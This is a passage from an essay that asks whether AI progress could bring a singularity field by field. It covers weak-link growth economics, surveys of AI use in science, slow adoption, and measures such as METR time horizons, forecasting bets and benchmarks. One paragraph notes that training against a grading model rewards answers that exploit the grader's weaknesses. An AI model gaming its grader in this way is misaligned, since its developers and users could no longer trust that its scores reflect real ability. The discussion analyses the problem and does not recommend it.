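Reed's isolated laboratory is also an idealisation. AI companies already sell their models to businesses, whose employees correct the output, accept it or throw it away. The companies could learn a great deal from these decisions if their customers let them. Reed would reply that this supports his argument, because progress would then depend on how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI and shares its data.

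The most direct reply is to build verifiers for the fields that lack them. In medicine, doctors can list what a good answer to a patient must do, such as ask about other drugs or advise an urgent visit, and a second model can grade answers against the list. Developers can train forecasting models on questions about events that have happened but that the models haven't read about. Lawyers could compare pairs of briefs, and a model could learn to predict which brief they would prefer.

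All of these give quick verdicts, and they probably help a model reach the level of a competent professional, but it is harder to use them to train a model beyond that level. A list of criteria contains what doctors already know, so an answer better than the doctors' may score no higher than theirs, or lower. A model that grades other models also has weaknesses, and training rewards answers that exploit them, much as the attacking program exploited KataGo's. If a grader wrongly passes one answer in a hundred, and only one in ten thousand of a model's answers is truly superior, about 99 of every 100 answers that pass will be wrong.

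Forecasting suffers least from this, since events eventually show which forecasts were right, whatever the experts believed. But checking is slow for the questions people care about most. An AI system can practise on a thousand past elections in an afternoon, but it could not find out whether its advice on a new pension scheme was sound until the people who followed that advice had retired.

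## How tasks that AI cannot do hold back the whole

Slow checking limits how fast AI can learn a field. It also limits what people gain afterwards, since even a drug that AI designs quickly must still go through trials. Economists call a task that limits the output of a whole process a weak link. In their favourite example, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

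If most of the economy works like this, AI could become superhuman in nearly every domain while growth carried on much as before, and no single event would mark the singularity. The argument doesn't assume any limit on how intelligent AI can become.

### The arithmetic of weak links

Economists express the idea with a production function, a formula that gives the output from a set of inputs. The usual choice has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Suppose a process needs n tasks, that X₁, X₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people or machines perform, and that the weights a₁, a₂ and so on add up to 1. Output is then:

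Y = (a₁X₁^r + a₂X₂^r + … + aₙXₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so a very large X adds almost nothing to the sum and the scarce tasks determine the output.

With two equally weighted tasks and one unit of each, Y is 1. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and Y = 1/(½/X₁ + ½/X₂). Making the first task 1,000 times better raises Y to 1/(0.0005 + 0.5), which is just under 2. If σ is 2, then r is ½, and the same improvement raises Y to (½√1000 + ½)², or about 266. With ten equally weighted tasks and σ at 0.5, making nine of them unlimited removes their terms from the sum and leaves Y = 1/(1/10), so output can rise at most tenfold.

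| Elasticity σ | One of two tasks becomes 1,000 times better | One of two tasks becomes unlimited | Nine of ten tasks become unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times the output | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | 266 times | No limit | No limit |

These figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If ten workers each did one task and machines took over nine, all ten workers could move to the remaining task and do ten times as much of it. With σ at 0.5, output would then rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The real gain would probably lie between the two, because workers trained for one job, such as accounting, may be less productive in another, such as electrical work.

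Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the formula to the American economy. If machines become unlimited at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP, so with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. If AI became unlimited at all the cognitive work people do, which they take to be a third of GDP, the gain would still be less than a fifth. If everyone who had done that work moved to the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 per cent, which is large but happens only once and falls far short of a singularity.

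### How easily one task replaces another

All of this depends on σ being below 1, and the evidence for that is indirect. Economists have often estimated how easily firms replace labour with capital, such as machinery, and have almost always found an elasticity below 1. The average in one analysis that pools earlier estimates is 0.3. If anything, these estimates should overstate σ, because replacing labour with capital partly means moving tasks from people to machines, whereas σ describes how well one task makes up for another.

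Spending on computers is further evidence of this. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet according to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to computers peaked at about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have shifted more of their spending towards it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as noting that the computers on our desks have about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive.

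Jones and Tonetti's model already allows for AI replacing people far more easily than a desktop computer does, because it treats people and machines as perfect substitutes within any one task. The elasticity concerns substitution between tasks, such as whether more software can make up for less electrical wiring. Better AI changes how many tasks machines can do, but not this elasticity. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to whether weak links seriously constrain growth. In this model, that depends mainly on how many tasks will still need people, and for how long.

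### When partial automation is enough for an explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite, while a Type II explosion reaches the kind of vertical asymptote that Ord examined for AI research. Whether either occurs depends on σ and on how many tasks machines can do:

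| What machines take over | Elasticity between tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of research tasks | Below 1 | Usually a one-off gain, with no lasting rise in growth |
| Each year, a constant share of the tasks that remain | Below 1 | Steady growth, if that share isn't too high |
| All tasks in producing goods | Any | Type I explosion, if technology keeps improving |
| All tasks in research | Any | Type II explosion, if existing ideas help people or machines find new ones |
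| Enough of the tasks in both goods and research | Exactly 1 | Type II explosion without full automation |

The most surprising case, steady growth, relies on an effect that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its products become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so the slow industries make up more and more of the economy. Farming is the standard example. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share approaches 100 per cent, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. Machines in such an economy could surpass people in one field after another without growth speeding up.

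With an elasticity of exactly 1, partial automation can be enough to make output infinite in finite time. If machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and existing ideas help moderately in finding new ones (an exponent of one half in the model), this happens when 1 per cent more ideas raise output by more than half a per cent. With an elasticity above 1, ordinary investment would bring an explosion under fairly general conditions, even without automation. That is one reason Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 the natural case.

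### Seventy years of automation, and the next fifty

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for new tasks, at least 87 per cent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Improving machines at the same tasks soon stops helping, because the tasks machines don't do become the constraint. Growth continued because businesses kept moving more tasks to machines.

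The estimate rests on weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. Given its answers, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation happened half as fast as those answers imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 points and little of the result remains. They label their March 2026 draft preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

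They then project future growth, assuming that both research and production are automated. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

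That exception matters enormously, but only in the long run. In the slower projection, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy that eventually automates everything with one in which people must always do 3 per cent of tasks. The two are indistinguishable for 75 years. Eventually, growth explodes in the first economy, while in the second it falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at the remaining tasks.

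Automation helps produce ideas, the ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. The strength of this feedback depends mostly on how fast automation proceeds. If machines eventually take over all but a vanishing share of tasks, growth explodes when a measure of the feedback exceeds 1, even with a constant population. Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the measure is (0.5 + 1.43x)/3, where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For American business, x has been about 1.7, which puts the measure just below 1. If x were 1.75, the measure would reach 1. The calm projection is therefore very close to the dividing line, and the value of x came from ChatGPT. For the computer industry the measure is about 2, but even then the explosion takes about 40 years, because growth stays finite until the last weak links are nearly gone.

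### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs that an explosion in economic growth is already on its way. He treats the key question as how easily information technology can replace other inputs. In his illustrative simulation, the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, so computers can gradually replace workers, and technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective every year. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation is constant and no machine has to improve itself.

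The model makes six testable predictions. For example, productivity growth should speed up as the singularity approaches, and capital owners' share of income should rise towards 100 per cent. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the best estimates had the opposite sign to the one predicted in four of the six cases. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* notes that productivity growth was slowing down, and reports Nordhaus's conclusion that a singularity is not near, meaning not before 2100.

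Jones and Tonetti's more recent figures show that capital's share of income in American business rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. Nordhaus's model predicts such a rise, but at the same pace the share would take nearly another 150 years to reach 100 per cent. The share that goes to computers is falling, which is evidence against the model, since information capital is supposed to drive the whole process.

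These figures are reasonable evidence that no explosion had begun by 2023. They are much weaker evidence about the next few decades, because most of them predate today's AI and the tests could miss an explosion that starts late. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes even though capital's share settles at about 36 per cent, so watching that share would not provide a warning.

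### What happens when the last links go

The formula that restrains growth early on makes it very steep at the end. With σ at 0.5, and machines unlimited at every task they can do, output is 1 divided by the share of tasks left to people. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of all tasks every year, starting from none, and displaced workers stay out of other jobs:

| Year | Tasks left to people | Output compared with the start |
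|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 50 | 50% | 2 |
| 90 | 10% | 10 |
| 99 | 1% | 100 |
| 100 | None | No limit in the model |

Output takes 50 years to double, but it rises tenfold between year 90 and year 99. The crossings happen on different dates and none causes another, yet on a graph of output they would look like a single event.

This route to a single event differs from Good's, which needs a common cause. The event also differs in kind, because the sudden change is in how much the economy produces rather than in what AI can do. In the example, machines surpass people in most domains decades before the explosion. The explosion also depends on the last tasks being automated. In the steady-growth case of Aghion and colleagues, machines keep taking over a constant share of the remaining tasks, so some tasks are always left.

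Optimists think the remaining tasks will be automated much sooner than the economists project. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth that year is 9.6 per cent in the March draft and 13 per cent in the version the post cites. Both sides can use the same model, so their disagreement is largely over forecasts for AI and robots, which growth data from before 2023 can't settle.

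AI could also find ways around a scarce input. Jones and Tonetti define tasks by their purpose, such as tilling the soil, which farmers once did by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. AI might invent new ways to do other tasks. For instance, if a computer model predicted side effects reliably enough, regulators might accept smaller or shorter drug trials. But Kelly's objection to simulated cells applies too, since somebody would first have to check the predictions against real patients.

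Robots would remove many of the physical limits. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that seem likely to need people for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, and playing professional sport. A sufficiently dexterous robot could do the wiring, but it could not replace footballers in the same way, because spectators want to watch people play.

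However, a task that AI cannot do holds back only the work that needs it, whereas the CES formula treats the economy as one process, like a shuttle launch, in which everything depends on everything else. If AI and robots could do every task involved in making more robots, chips and power stations, the output of those industries could grow explosively while people still ran every kindergarten. Total growth might look modest, because people would spend most of their income on whatever remained scarce. Coey (2025) similarly argues, in discussing Baumol's effect, that slow total growth is compatible with a radical transformation of broad sectors and a large rise in living standards. He therefore considers the total mostly a distraction and asks how much AI will raise productivity in each sector.

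That reply weakens the economists' case against dramatic change, but it doesn't restore the case for a single event. Some sectors could grow explosively while others hardly grow, as the domain-by-domain conception predicts. Harm could also be uneven. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since breaking one link is enough to damage a chain.

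### Scientists with more ideas than experiments

Research is a good place to look for weak links, because AI helps a great deal with some of its tasks and hardly at all with others. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 American and British scientists. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* adds that for about 44 per cent, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

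The weak-link model predicts this pattern, and the growing backlog of untested ideas resembles the unabsorbed "glut" that Vinge imagined. But the figures are scientists' impressions, not counts of discoveries, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have overrepresented frequent AI users. A backlog can also grow because the extra hypotheses are poor. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study didn't measure their quality, though he suspects many are worth investigating.

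The obstacle is largest in fields where testing an idea requires a laboratory. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

Economists at Anthropic have tried to estimate what this difference would mean for output. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions and includes scenarios for faster research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) gives the main results, which assume a constant research budget:

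| Field | With current AI, widely adopted | If AI did all non-physical research |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and statistics | About 2 times the output | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.4 times | 3 to 4 times |

The weak-link formula gives a similar answer from the share of time that scientists in laboratory fields spend on physical work, which is about 40 per cent. If AI did all their thinking, these scientists could spend all their time in the laboratory and do 2.5 times as much physical work. With σ at 0.3, their output would rise 3.7 times. So even complete automation of thinking would leave chemistry several times slower than with good laboratory robots. These modelled figures leave out much of the cost of equipment and materials, which would probably lower the laboratory gains further.

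The best evidence on output comes from a randomised trial reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). The trial gave 400 social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents two months of free access to one. More of them used AI for data analysis (42 per cent, against 35 per cent of a control group) and for checking whether their results were robust (39 against 28 per cent). After six months they had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Anthropic sells the agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. Six months is a short time in social science, and the extra projects may yet become papers. If they don't, something later in the research process is holding them back.

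What scientists ask AI to do may be part of the explanation. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Faster reading and writing help little if experiments limit the pace of research. Still, 98 per cent of those who answered the paper's survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

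### Slow adoption

Even when AI can do a task, people may take years to let it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products, and they think adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and laws can change. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories and reorganised work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

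Individual scientists have taken up AI tools fairly quickly. In Anthropic's survey, the share of quantitative social scientists who regularly used coding agents doubled from 20 to 40 per cent between March and October 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that using a tool is only the first step. The trial supports them, since journals, data providers and ethics boards still work much as they did before.

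Electricity may also be a poor guide because AI, unlike a motor, can help plan its own introduction. A system that could do everything a new employee does would fit into an existing office without much reorganisation. New firms can also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. This works best in fields like software, where a newcomer needs little more than computers. It works less well in medicine, where a new hospital needs buildings, licences and patients' trust, and a new medical AI needs approval from regulators.

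Slow adoption would therefore spread out the effects of AI over time, even if all the abilities arrived together. A software company and a hospital could get the same superhuman system on the same day and still change ten years apart.

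## How a partial singularity could be measured

Adoption can be so slow that economic figures would show a singularity in medicine very late. It makes more sense to measure AI's capabilities in a field than how the field has used them. Each of the three usual meanings of "singularity" (acceleration, unpredictability and self-improvement) suggests a test that a field could fail.

### Telling one growth curve from another

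A measure x that grows exponentially follows x = a·exp(bt) and always takes the same time to double. Hyperbolic growth follows x = k/(T − t), which becomes infinite at date T, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is the earlier model of self-improvement with e equal to 1. A smaller positive e also leads to a finite date, but the doubling times shorten more gradually. Plotting 1/x is a simple way to tell hyperbolic from exponential growth. If growth is hyperbolic, 1/x falls in a straight line to zero at T, while if it is exponential, 1/x flattens out without reaching zero.

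Suppose one measure of each kind starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year:

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | Infinite |

During the first year the curves differ by at most about 6 per cent, and few measures of AI are that accurate. Half the time to the asymptote therefore passes before anyone could tell the curves apart. Ord proved more generally that no limited run of data can settle the matter. A practical test has to use a weaker criterion, such as doubling times that shorten several times in a row on a measure chosen in advance.

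A score that stops at 100 per cent can't pass even this test, because neither curve has an upper limit. Under Epoch AI's formula for benchmark scores, ability that rises by the same amount each year might produce scores of 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent. Steady progress then looks like acceleration up to 50 per cent and a slowdown after it. Converting scores to odds removes the limit, since 50 per cent is 1 to 1 and 98 per cent is 49 to 1. But near the top, a few mistakes in the answer key can determine the odds.

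Cam Pedersen's half-serious essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* shows how easily curve-fitting goes wrong. Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five series: scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test), the number of tokens a dollar buys, the gaps between major model releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and a count of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. For each series, Pedersen tried many values of T, the date at which the hyperbola goes to infinity, and looked for the best fit. If a series is really a straight line, the fit keeps improving as T moves later, because a hyperbola with a very distant T is almost straight. Only the count of papers had a best-fitting date, which was a Tuesday in 2034.

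Pedersen concludes that human excitement is heading for a singularity while "machines are improving at a constant rate". He acknowledges that the Copilot series has only two data points, so a hyperbola can fit it perfectly, and that MMLU scores are the wrong shape because they are near their ceiling. After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them, and the predicted date didn't change by even a millisecond.

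Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line means exponential improvement, not a constant rate. Pedersen also ruled out exponentials because they don't reach infinity, and so never compared one with the hyperbola. Fitting a hyperbola to ordinary exponential growth in the number of papers would still have produced a best-fitting date.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure without a built-in ceiling comes from METR, which times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to an AI agent's successes and failures on those tasks. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent itself can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the time horizons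 of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

The doublings did get shorter, however. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The doubling time is shrinking much more slowly than in a hyperbola where each doubling takes half as long as the one before, though a smaller positive e could produce this pattern.

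An apparent speed-up could also come from the measurement scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A series of models improving steadily would appear to speed up as it entered the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down as it left.

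Longer time horizons are measured with less data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where all the leading models' progress in 2025 took place. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. In June 2026 it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability (METR, 2026). The measure therefore has a ceiling, set by the longest tasks anyone has prepared.

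A horizon also conceals a lot of variation. GPT-5 had one of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Differences between fields are far larger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to existing benchmarks:

| Field, mid-2025 | 50 per cent horizon | Doubling time |
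|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use was about two years behind the leading group but improving at a similar rate, so fields would cross a given threshold at different times, as the domain-by-domain conception describes. These estimates are rough because METR often had to guess how long tasks take people. METR also says that benchmarks leave out most of the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Time horizons don't work at all in some fields, because the length of a task has little to do with its difficulty. For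 example, models answer questions about an hour-long video nearly as well as questions about a short one.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The best models still moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", but a change between verbal grades can't be fitted to a curve.

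### Forecasters' errors

Testing for unpredictability requires probabilistic forecasts recorded before the event. The usual score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 50 per cent loses 1 bit, and one who gave it 12.5 per cent loses 3.

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, used this method in early 2022. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI could win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025 below 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it above 16. They staked credibility instead of money. If it happened, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or 1 bit, on Christiano. If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit.

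In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, by Willison, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet, and that its method was not specific to the contest. Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about whether the result met the exact terms, which required an AI built before the contest. One argued that it satisfied Yudkowsky's own wording, which was that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

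Yudkowsky came closer, but he had also thought it unlikely. His forecast of 16 per cent loses 2.6 bits, against 3.6 for Christiano's. This is only one event, and Christiano wrote that neither of them had particularly careful views. A commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16 per cent. The medal is also a noisy measure. A former contestant who had served on a competition jury argued in a comment that a program built for mechanical methods might have scored 35 of the 42 points in 2015 without being able to attempt the hardest problem.

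A series of forecasts is more informative than a single bet, and the direction of the errors matters. If forecasters are always too cautious, they can correct for it by forecasting earlier dates, and the field becomes predictable again. The kind of unpredictability Vinge had in mind would persist after such corrections, and might appear as large errors in both directions or as forecast ranges so wide that they exclude almost nothing.

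Forecasts for software have been wrong in both directions. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but horizons didn't get that long. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance of more than about 15 hours. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast had been too low. But the 95 per cent confidence interval on METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wide enough to contain Cotra's whole forecast, so it's hard to know how wrong the forecast was.

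In mathematics, the famous forecasting errors have all been predictions that AI would take longer than it did. The clearest case is the forecast of 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis, made days before the proof. But people tend to remember surprises like this one, and nobody reports the still-open problems that forecasters expected AI to have solved by now.

### How much a field speeds itself up

A test for self-improvement would measure how much of a field's output is used in its further work, and how much faster the field then advances with the same people, money and computing power. An advertisement or floor plan does almost nothing to speed up the next one, but a theorem helps people prove other theorems. A better AI coding tool helps programmers build its successor, so the effect should be strongest in software.

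METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a direct way to measure part of this loop. The researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used a single task whose result is easy to score. It measured how much a newer model helps compared with an older one, which is more relevant to a feedback loop than a comparison with no AI.

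Research labour can speed up more than progress does. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers the speedup in labour from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, better methods must account for all of the change, which means they advanced perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

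Cotra stresses how uncertain this is, but it shows why self-reports are a poor test. A company whose researchers truthfully say they work ten times faster may be improving its models only twice as fast.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a better measure. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that automated research plausibly caused the change. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The measurement may be too imprecise to settle this, since Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Forecasters did poorly here too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

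Passing this threshold once wouldn't show that a feedback loop exists. The pace would also have to double again without an unusual rise in outside inputs.

### Grids and profiles

Other instruments describe how capable AI is at a given moment, and most compare it with people. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed the most influential one, a grid with separate columns for narrow and general systems. Its rows run from no AI through "emerging", "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of adults with the skill), "expert" (the 90th) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). In September 2023, the group rated the leading language models competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging overall.

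In this grid, a crossing is a move up the narrow column, and the single-event conception predicts a rapid climb up the general column. But with only two columns, a system that has mastered half of all fields fits neither. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism and proposed five degrees of generality instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that placing systems unambiguously requires a standard set of tasks, which didn't exist at the time.

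In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced the grid with a profile of scores on ten equally weighted abilities, taken from a theory of human intelligence. They defined artificial general intelligence as matching a well-educated adult on all ten. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 had full marks in reading and writing and in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. They recommend publishing the whole profile because they think the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90 per cent but could not form memories would be badly impaired.

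The profile shows unevenness, but it can't detect a partial singularity. GPT-5 already scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics in 2025, on questions up to calculus, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same score. Lower scores are also somewhat ambiguous. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

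DeepMind's newer scheme has a similar limit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking systems on ten faculties, such as attention and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system could outperform everyone in the sample and still be far behind a good research chemist. The faculties also cut across fields, so the results wouldn't give a date for a singularity in medicine or law.

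*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) comes closer to a measure of a partial singularity. It scores a system separately on each family of tasks, based on the system's worst result in that family, and adds a coefficient that is above zero when the system keeps improving itself without help. A system must do well in every family to reach the top levels. Measuring a partial singularity would mean dropping that requirement and estimating the coefficient separately for each field, which nobody has yet done.

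### Paid work, and tests that stop working

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The index is the share of projects on which the agent's result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent in November 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent.

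In odds, that is a 27-fold rise in 13 months, or a doubling roughly every 11 or 12 weeks. But as with Pedersen's Copilot series, any curve with two parameters can fit two readings, so they can't show whether the rise is accelerating. The index also combines many trades and records no result higher than matching a professional. Weighting the projects by price wouldn't necessarily measure difficulty, because METR found no significant relation between what a job paid and the success of OpenAI's o1 on a test made of freelance programming jobs.

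High scores on such tests don't guarantee that a system can hold a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) evaluated six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

A model's score on a test can depend heavily on the setup used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test on which people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1 per cent when it launched in March 2026. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes November results from ARC Prize, which runs the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent using the standard one. Only the first score would mean that AI has matched people on this test. The setup also changes which model is ahead, since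 Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard one.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. They concede that a model will seem more intelligent with a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator. This approach is reasonable for dating when a system reaches human level, as long as the human competitors get their tools too. But the setup has to stay the same when measuring acceleration, or an improvement in the harness will look like an improvement in the model.

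SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of software repair, failed in another way. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (September 2026), OpenAI declared it no longer useful in February 2026. Models had seen some of its problems in training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A rise of a few points near the top could therefore come from better programming, better recall of training problems, or luck with faulty tests. When researchers replace a benchmark with a harder one, scores start again near zero, which interrupts the long series needed for curve-fitting.

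### The three tests in four fields

The table applies the tests to the evidence available in early December 2026.

| Field | Acceleration | Unpredictability | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Not found: steady gains in Elo ratings mean exponential odds at most, and top play is now near a ceiling | Lacks data: no scored series of forecasts | Limited: self-play improves a program's moves, but people improved the method |
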